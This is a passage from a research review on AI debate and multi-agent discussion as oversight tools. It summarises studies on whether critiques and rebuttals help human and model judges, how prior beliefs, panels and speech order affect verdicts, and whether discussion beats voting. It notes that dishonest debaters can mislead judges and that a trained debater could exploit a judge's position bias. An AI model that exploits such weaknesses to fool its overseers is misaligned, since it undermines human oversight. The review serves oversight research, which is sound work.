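In the three pairings that benefited in May, one critique produced almost all of the gain. Adding the rebuttals changed one verdict out of 120 for Gemini, seven out of 119 for Opus and 36 out of 976 for the large Qwen pairing. The Qwen pairing's accuracy fell slightly with the rebuttals, and it would have risen by less than four points even if all 36 changes had been corrections. The full debate also cost about twice as much, at $1.55 per puzzle for Opus compared with $0.76 for a single critique.

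The small Qwen judge behaved differently on code. Rebuttals turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and only 28 acceptances into rejections. Its overall error rate barely changed, because it accepted more right solutions as well as more wrong ones. But the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from about 32% to 43%, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

The rules of the experiment may have made rebuttals less useful. The critic's opening assessment was already long and often included several worked tests. Neither side could change position afterwards, so a critic that discovered an error late, as in the tree problem, had no honest way to report it. Both sides also spoke simultaneously in each round, so neither could answer a new objection until the next round. Later turns might be more useful in a format that let the critic change its mind, or made the debaters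 narrow the dispute as in the 1,024-step calculation.

The result also applies only to verdicts at test time. In training runs with a deliberately weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal did help.

### Mathematics

The June extension used three sets of olympiad problems, with 721 to 745 problems per pairing. Compared with consultancy, debate helped the large Qwen and gpt-oss pairings and had no clear effect on the small Qwen pairing. These results brought the team's total to five successes in eight tests.

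That total depends heavily on the baseline. On mathematics, all three judges did worse after consultancy than with the answer alone, apparently because the proposer's defence persuaded them to agree. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 with no speeches. The small Qwen judge fell from 0.625 to 0.575. Only the large Qwen pairing gained from the exchange, and it did at least as well with a single critique as with a full debate.

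Elasky and colleagues describe the answer-only judge as the closest match to ordinary RLAIF, so it is the fairer comparison for a developer deciding whether to add a critic. Compared with that judge, full debate raised macro-F1 by about five points or more in four of the eight tests. In the other four, the change ranged from a one-point gain to a five-point loss.

Mathematics problems with a single final answer are also an awkward test of critics. The judge has to rule on the answer, but a critic can correctly identify a false step in a solution whose answer is right. In the original version of the post, the team had decided against using such problems because models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. The same thing happened on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. The team thought that grading each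 part of a solution separately would work better. The June results still use final answers, though the team first corrected many of the labels in one of the problem sets.

### Why the two studies disagree

Between February and May, the team changed the models, tasks, format and measure without testing each change separately.

The measure can't explain the reversal, since plain accuracy also rose in the successful May pairings. Dropping the second proposer probably helped, because two wrong solutions could no longer support each other, but it isn't the whole explanation. Debate also did poorly with a single proposer in February, with five losses, two ties and one win, compared with six losses and two ties with two proposers.

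More capable models are a plausible cause. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies and showed no clear gain from debate in either, even though its debater in May was much stronger. But capability and task are hard to separate in the May results, because Gemini and Opus worked only on puzzles and the Qwen and gpt-oss models only on code. The eight tests in the June table also cover only five pairs of models, and in each pair the debater and the judge come from the same family. They may miss the same errors, which a critic from another developer would notice. The team planned to test mixed pairs.

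The judge's prompt also matters. The original prompt for code instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. In one debate, both sides correctly agreed that a solution was right, but the judge rejected it for a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented. Elasky and colleagues therefore tried a simpler prompt, and also a stronger judge, on the same large Qwen transcripts.

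| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate score hardly changes, while the consultancy score rises by almost 13 points. About half of the original gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at judging without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the test on the puzzles, so the Gemini and Opus gains may also depend on the prompt. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because that judge began returning verdicts in a form the software could not read.

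### A check before use

Since the benefit varies so much, Elasky and colleagues recommend a trial on a small sample of the intended tasks with known answers. A developer first compares the critic's assessments with those of a judge that sees only the answers. If the critic is more accurate, the developer runs some short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or merely repeats them. If either check fails, the researchers think more rounds are unlikely to help.

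In the gpt-oss results, debate between the same two models had no advantage over consultancy on code but was five points more accurate on mathematics, so the trial has to use the intended task. A third condition, in which the judge was given only the answer, would have shown that the mathematics gain disappears against this simpler baseline.

So far, the rule mostly explains the pairings it was based on. The team has not published a case where it first measured a critic's advantage and then correctly predicted the effect of debate on new models. The trial also needs trustworthy labels, which are hard to get for research plans and other work that people can't easily check. Even for code, a faulty test can easily make a correct verdict look like a false positive, as the February tasks show.

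## Human judges and their prior beliefs

The human judges in the hidden-text studies had little reason to prefer one answer before the debate began. But a person who supervises an AI system often already has an opinion, which may be wrong. Carro and colleagues used their before-and-after comparison to test whether debate can correct such opinions. Their study, accepted at NeurIPS 2026, analysed the decisions of 507 people and also tested model judges.

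### Debates about whether a technology exists

The ten topics included supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then chose between two more specific claims. In one pair, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the second was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. After that, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy gave three speeches, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up.

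In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argues that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Judges have to decide which debater to believe, unless they remember Concorde and can settle the matter themselves.

The table shows the results for individual judges. The p-values allow for the number of tests.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer | p |
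|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then the same question, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% | 0.118 |
| Debate, then the same question, before talking to two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% | 1.0 |

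The main result, and the only significant one in the table, is that accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Of the 92 people, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Since most of the group started out wrong, 13 or 14 of those 23 switches would have been corrections if people had switched at random. The low starting point therefore explains part of the gain but probably not all of it. The final score is also not clearly better than guessing, because coin tosses would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time.

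The last two groups in the table had done exactly the same task by this point, and their accuracy started near 50%. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people switching to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Debate probably helps people with questions like these, but a gain of about ten points is a safer estimate than sixteen.

The contrast between debate and consultancy is weaker than the gains suggest. After the session, 53 of 92 people were right with debate and 39 of 80 with consultancy, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gains differ so much partly because the debate group started ten points lower. Worryingly, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

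Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their evidence is very weak. The third group read one debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. This group scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0). The score was close to that of the people who answered the debated question, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher.

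Accuracy on the specific question rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the right one. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. In every condition, people who began with the wrong general belief still ended up wrong more often than right. After a debate, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts.

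### People with strong views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines and masks. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, and the judges could question them. The debaters could cite web pages that the judges could not see, including some containing misinformation.

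| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups by about seven points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Having an opponent in the debate gave some protection, as mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

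The comparison with consultancy is unreliable because of how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 people did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges were more careful and more practised. Selection is less likely to explain the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, because those figures come from the same judges before and after each debate. That gain is similar in size to the ten points in the newer study.

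### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight models as well. The table shows the models' accuracy when they judged without any assigned belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
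| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | under 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss after debate are significant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost six points after debate, which could be chance, and nearly eight after consultancy (p = 0.041). The models had probably met most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled. Although people improved and most models didn't, every model except Gemma was more accurate after the debate than the 92 people in the headline result.

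Much of the small models' loss came from the order of the speeches. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A trained debater could exploit this systematic error, but a developer can catch it by showing the judge each debate in both orders.

To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to the model judges. They told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective and set aside their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When assigned the wrong belief, GPT-5.2's score fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues accept that the instructions may conflict, so the results may show how each model resolves the conflict more than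 how it weighs arguments.

In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges did better with an assigned persona and set of beliefs (up to 78.5%) than without them (69.8%). Because similar methods gave such different results, a model told to hold a belief seems a poor substitute for a person who holds it.

### Panels of judges

A panel might correct for one judge's mistaken beliefs. Carro and colleagues tested this with human judges by sorting 216 participants, after the experiment, into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote gave the right answer in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. A vote weighted by each judge's confidence gave the right answer in 33 groups (45.8%) before and 47 (65.3%) after. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028).

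Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method for human judges, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups. The votes also came from people already counted in the table of individual results, so they are not independent evidence that debate works. Voting exaggerates the judges' individual tendency to be right or wrong. With three independent judges, the majority is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 43% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

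Unlike voting, discussion did not help people. The 127 people in the fourth row of the table discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The researchers built panels of three or seven model judges, assigning the right belief to a bare majority in some panels and a bare minority in others. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels drew on five models with different personas. No panel rule significantly improved on the judges' accuracy before the debate, and larger panels did no better than small ones. Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), but about half of that rise only recovered accuracy lost during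 the debate.

The table shows how often judges who were outnumbered in their panel changed sides during the discussion.

| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave in to the majority more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, even though they had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive, which would count against the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Alternatively, they say, judges with the wrong belief may have held to their instructions more firmly. The gap in three-judge panels is not significant (p = 0.55, or 0.22 after allowing for confidence).

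The evidence that judges follow the majority is much stronger. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of outnumbered judges changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. The reversal in mixed panels is also well supported for seven judges (p < 0.001), but those panels varied both the models and the personas, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal.

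### Judging code without knowing how to program

A debater who knows a few facts about supersonic aircraft has only a narrow advantage. A group at New York University wanted a much wider gap in knowledge, so it asked people who could not program to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges, after which the group dropped the project. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and could use a search engine.

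| Pilot | Debaters | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier code | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder code | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function. It appears to convert 8 to base 3, which would give 22, but it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so it returns 222. Such a bug is easy to miss, but most of the dishonest arguments in the pilots were much easier to see through. One consultant had to argue that the text "Hello world" contains a sentence starting with "I", and resorted to calling the function's logic metaphorical.

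Consultancy was meant to show that a dishonest model could fool these judges. The model almost never did, which left little for an opposing debater to correct, so the postmortem doesn't treat the scores as evidence against debate. Claude 3 Opus often refused to defend wrong answers on easy questions or switched sides. On harder questions it defended them more readily, but the honest debater also made more mistakes. The group concluded that such experiments need models trained to mislead. The small lead for consultancy could also be chance, since there were only 20 debates and 20 consultancies in total.

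### Short speeches and long reasoning

Carro and colleagues describe their questions as structurally simple. The questions are hard because people lack a fact, which a debater can supply in a sentence. In the published examples for all ten topics, the true side says that the technology or discovery is real, so the honest debater can usually cite a named achievement. No domain expert checked the statements, and some are arguable. One marked true says that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether it has depends on what counts as an organ.

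These experiments are therefore more like the hidden-text setting than the password code. They are good evidence about whether people will give up a mistaken belief when two models present opposing accounts of the facts, but they don't show whether a person could follow an argument in which each step depends on the one before. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could become too long for a human judge to follow. A whole debate in the 2026 study had at most 600 words. The 2020 physics debates, with their obfuscated arguments, came closer to testing long reasoning with human judges.

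Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study tested whether the later speeches helped. Every debate in both studies had three rounds, and judges gave a verdict only before and after it, so the opening speeches alone might have produced the whole gain. Asking judges for a provisional verdict after each round would show where their opinions changed, but committing to an early answer might make them slower to abandon it.

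## How accuracy changes over rounds of group discussion

When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate in small groups, accuracy barely changed but confidence rose. Group discussion among models has no separate judge, and researchers have measured its accuracy round by round in far more detail than they have for judged debate.

### The procedure and its first results

In most of the tests by Du and colleagues, three copies of one model first answered independently. They then read one another's answers and revised their own for a set number of rounds, and the most common final answer became the group's answer. If the independent answers count as round one, three models and three rounds take nine model calls. Some papers count only the revisions, so "two rounds" can mean either two or three answers from each model.

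The table shows the original results with GPT-3.5, on 100 problems of each kind. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One model reviewing its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote among three models, no discussion | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Discussion, three models, two rounds | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Discussion beat voting by 12.8 points on arithmetic, a gap too large to be noise, and by four points on GSM8K, which is about the size of the margins of error. However, the comparison favoured discussion, which used at least six model calls per problem while the vote used three. On arithmetic, accuracy rose with each round of discussion up to the fourth and then levelled off. Prompts that made the models more stubborn slowed agreement but led to better final answers.

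These gains are now mostly of historical interest. The arithmetic problems were sums such as 12+15×21+0−3×27, which GPT-3.5 often got wrong. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), a model with only 1.2 billion parameters got 100 out of 100 similar sums right without help.

### How many rounds are worth having

Later papers disagree about the best number of rounds. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) covers results published up to February 2025. According to the review, accuracy peaked at the second round in one study and around the fourth in two others, and stopped improving after about three rounds in two more. In another study, results were unstable between three and ten rounds, and in yet another, accuracy declined slightly, then jumped from the ninth round to the tenth. Few of the papers gave standard errors, and many stopped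 at three or four rounds. Any noisy curve has a highest point, so some of these peaks are probably due to chance.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran several discussion methods on 13 sets of questions under the same conditions. They tested longer discussions with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off over the rounds, and on MATH it fell slightly after the first few.

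Adding models seemed to work better than adding rounds. On MATH, accuracy was 53.4% with two models, 55.8% with three, 53.4% with four, 57.0% with five and 56.6% with six. Going from two models to six added 16 correct answers out of 500. A vote among five independent answers from the same Llama model, without discussion, scored 56.8%, about the same as six models in discussion, so the benefit of a larger group may come entirely from having more votes.

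Ferreira and colleagues give the clearest figures for each round. They formed ten teams of three different open models, ranging from all strong to all weak. They gave every team the same 100 problems from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and the same 100 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

| When the team votes | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average |
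|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On first answers | 93.5% | 91.7% | 74.1% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| After two rounds | 98.3% | 93.2% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| After three | 99.2% | 94.0% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 87.4% |
| After four | 99.2% | 94.3% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 87.5% |
| After five | 99.2% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 78.6% | 87.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came the first time the models read one another's answers. Three further rounds changed average accuracy by 0.2 points, and on CommonsenseQA the teams ended slightly less accurate than a vote on their first answers. The all-weak teams gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but later lost some of that gain. This resembles the pattern in judged debate, where one critique provided most of the benefit, though the procedures differ.

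### Groups that did worse after talking

In some groups, even the first few rounds lowered accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of revision. They tested ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five random samples of 100 questions from each set. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

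| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
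| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| Three Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The larger losses exceed the margins of error, though changes of a point or two do not. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, every group without GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, lost at least 3.8 points. The mathematics results were mixed, with an average change close to zero.

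Some groups improved through discussion but still scored below their strongest member. The group with one of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. The two weaker models had outvoted it before discussion, and discussion recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On GSM8K, the group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 4.4 points to reach 92.8%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%. In both cases, a developer who knew which model was strongest would have gotten more accurate answers by using it alone.

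These losses are hard to reconcile with the gains that Ferreira and colleagues found after the first exchange on the same question sets. They tested mostly newer models, which may revise their answers more sensibly. Scoring can also distort the result. Models often quote each other's answers before giving their own, so a program that records the first answer it finds may record the wrong model's. Ferreira and colleagues therefore scored the last answer stated.

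### Discussion against a vote at the same cost

A discussion among three models over three rounds produces nine answers. If it beats one answer from one model, the cause may be the eight extra attempts. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, in which a model answers the question nine times independently and the most common answer is chosen. There is still reason to expect discussion to do better, because a model that alone has the right answer could convince the others, whereas a vote would discard its answer.

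Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison with 23 open models ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. GPQA Diamond, in the last row, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Task | One answer | Discussion, three copies, three rounds | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
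| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer except on arithmetic, where most models had little room to improve. During discussion, models corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. But discussion did no better on any task than a vote among independent answers, and it did significantly worse on CommonsenseQA.

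Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion also scored lower than a vote among nine answers from the same models, by 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, the gap was 0.93 points.

Even with equal numbers of calls, discussion took 1.6 times as long as the vote and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because each model has to read the others' answers. The same number of tokens would be enough for about 30 independent answers, though reading a token usually costs less than writing one.

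Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated the computing time of each method. A single answer scored 64.3%, a vote among ten answers 68.7%, and a two-round discussion among four copies of the model 70.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so discussion's 1.3-point lead over the vote could be chance. Discussion also had more chances at a lucky high score, because it had two settings to tune, the number of models and the number of rounds, while the vote had one.

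Even in this favourable study, more rounds didn't reliably improve accuracy. They lowered it with two models and made no noticeable difference with more than two. Extra rounds sometimes helped on another set of reasoning tasks and with a smaller Llama, but the best discussion score always came from two rounds.

The results in M3MAD-Bench fall between these. Averaged over seven sets of text questions, discussion scored between 0.2 points below and 1.3 points above a vote among five answers, depending on which of five models took part. Discussion had a slight advantage in computation, with at least six model calls against the vote's five. It beat the vote with all five models on a set of medical exam questions, but lost with all five on GPQA, the set with the lowest scores, by 0.7 to 5.2 points. Most of those losses could individually be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that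 discussion helps most on the hardest questions.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that discussion only slightly beat voting on average, because losses on some questions offset most of the gains on others.

### One model working alone

Instead of debate or voting, a developer could ask a model to reconsider its own answer, use a larger model, or let one model reason for longer.

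*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared group discussion with solo revision, using groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. In discussion, each copy read the other nine copies' answers before revising its own. In solo revision, each copy received the same instructions but saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ran for three rounds and ended in a vote. On difficult mathematics and science questions, discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solo revision and was no more accurate. However, each copy saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning, which may be too little to convey a long calculation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against exchanging short summaries than against exchanging full solutions.

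Using a larger model can improve accuracy more than any arrangement of small ones. In experiments by Wunderlich and colleagues, every method that used Llama 3.1 8B scored below 53% on MMLU-Pro, even with more computation than the 70B model used for a single answer. The 70B model scored 64.3% with single answers.

There is less evidence on longer reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that having separate models reason at length and then vote helped more than anything else they tried. But they did not compare a discussion with one model reasoning on the same total token budget, and Wunderlich and colleagues tested no reasoning models. That comparison is probably the most useful one still to make for a developer using a current reasoning model.

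### Reasoning models and faulty comparisons

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, which can easily spoil a test of discussion. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, and each round of discussion adds to that text. When the transcript filled the window in tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the models returned empty answers, which the scoring software marked as wrong. With seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of final answers were empty on three of the tasks. On GPQA, that model's score rose from 24% with a window of about 16,000 tokens to 82% with one of about 131,000.

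A technical limit caused almost all of the gap between discussion and voting. In a comparison across all the models, discussion trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers fixed the limit and by 0.06 points afterwards.

A different fault made discussion look better than it was on GPQA. The software cut some reasoning models off at 4,096 tokens, so independent answers often stopped in the middle of a calculation, while models in later rounds could build on what the others had written and finish sooner. Discussion led by 3.2 points under this limit. After the researchers raised the limit, discussion trailed by 0.6 points, which was well within the margin of error.

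Three reasoning models in the study, the Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters, may be an exception. On GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, discussion scored higher than a vote among nine independent answers in eight of nine comparisons, by as much as seven points. But on GSM8K, the vote also scored lower than a single answer from each of these models. That is unusual when a model is right more than 90% of the time, and it could mean that another fault made the independent answers less accurate. Each result also rests on only 100 problems, so the comparisons should be repeated before anyone relies on them.

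The other limitation is that Ferreira and colleagues used small open models, partly because the strongest ones already solve nearly all the problems on these tests. Their results don't show how discussion would affect a frontier model's answers to problems it still gets wrong.

### Where discussion helps

The most promising results come from debates between models with different knowledge. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models whether people's behaviour in short stories fitted the etiquette of their country. The stories covered 75 countries, and the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer and then gave a final answer. In 19 of the 21 pairs, both models were more accurate than when they answered alone. Gemma-2's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 76.7%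 after an exchange with Llama-3, but only to 72.5% when it reflected on its own answer.

A larger model settled any remaining disagreements, so this was not pure group discussion. The same pair reached 79.7% with its help, but the larger model scored 79.2% alone. Ki and colleagues did not compare the exchanges with a vote among the same number of answers, so part of the improvement may again come from extra attempts.

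With that control in place, discussion produces few gains. Ferreira and colleagues found one significant gain in 20 comparisons of mixed teams, broken down by task and team type. That gain was 2.8 points on MMLU, for teams of four different models with the weakest included twice. With that many comparisons, one such gain could be luck. Teams of three strong models also scored an average of 0.44 points higher with discussion than with a vote.

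Group discussion often improves accuracy over a single answer, especially when the models start out weak or have different knowledge. It rarely beats a vote among the same number of answers, and then only by a small margin. The table lists the main results, with changes in percentage points. Round counts include the first answers where the paper makes this clear.

| Study | Models | Task | Rounds | Compared with | Change in accuracy |
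|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 2 | Vote among three | +12.8 |
| Du and colleagues | Three GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 2 | Vote among three | +4.0 |
| Wynn and colleagues | Ten groups of three | CommonsenseQA | 3 | Vote on first answers | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| Wynn and colleagues | Ten groups of three | MMLU | 3 | Vote on first answers | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| Wynn and colleagues | Ten groups of three | GSM8K | 3 | Vote on first answers | −6.8 to +4.4 |
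| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | Several | Earlier rounds | Slight fall |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, tested separately | Seven text sets | 2 | Vote among five | −0.2 to +1.3 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Ten mixed teams | Four sets | 2 | Vote on first answers | +2.6 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Ten mixed teams | Four sets | 5 | Two rounds | −0.2 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models, three copies each | Four sets | 3 | Vote among nine | −0.4 |
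| Ferreira and colleagues | 80 mixed teams | Four sets | 3 | Vote among nine | −1.0 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Four Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | 2 | Vote at similar cost | +1.3 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Ten copies of a 7–8B model | Hard mathematics and science | 3 | Revision without others' answers | None or a fall |
| Ki and colleagues | Gemma-2 with Llama-3 | Etiquette in 75 countries | One exchange | Gemma-2 alone | +7.8 |

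## Why further rounds can turn right answers into wrong ones

In each round of a group discussion, some models correct a mistake while others abandon a right answer. The losses in the previous section, and the gradual decline over rounds that *L-MAD* (2026) reports on legal questions, mean that abandoned right answers sometimes outnumber corrections. Researchers have proposed several reasons, some better supported than others.

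### Gains and losses in each round

Suppose that in every round a share f of the right answers turns wrong and a share g of the wrong answers turns right. If accuracy before the round is a, accuracy after it is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

Suppose a group starts with 75% of its answers right, and each round turns 10% of the right answers wrong (f = 0.10) and 15% of the wrong answers right (g = 0.15). Accuracy falls to 71% after one round, 68% after two and 66% after three, and it approaches g / (f + g), which is 60%. Although each wrong answer is more likely to change than each right one, accuracy falls because the group starts with three times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same rates, a group that started at 40% would rise toward 60%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who reconsiders a verdict after each rebuttal.

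Hard problems may lower g. A model that can't solve a problem learns little from copies that can't solve it either, and it may not recognise a correct solution when it reads one. If g drops to 0.05 in the example, accuracy approaches 33%. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) includes a similar assumption in a mathematical model, that wrong answers carried over from the previous round make correct reasoning less likely. There is some evidence for this assumption.

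In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of Qwen3-4B solve competition problems, read one another's solutions and revise once. They report the changes as shares of all answers. Dividing these by the shares of right and wrong answers the model gives when it works alone yields the rough values of f and g in the table.

| Problems | Right when working alone | Right answers lost (f) | Wrong answers corrected (g) |
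|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.9% | 9% | 34% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.9% | 5% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 24.8% | 5% | 6% |
| AIME 2025 | 24.9% | 3% | 3% |

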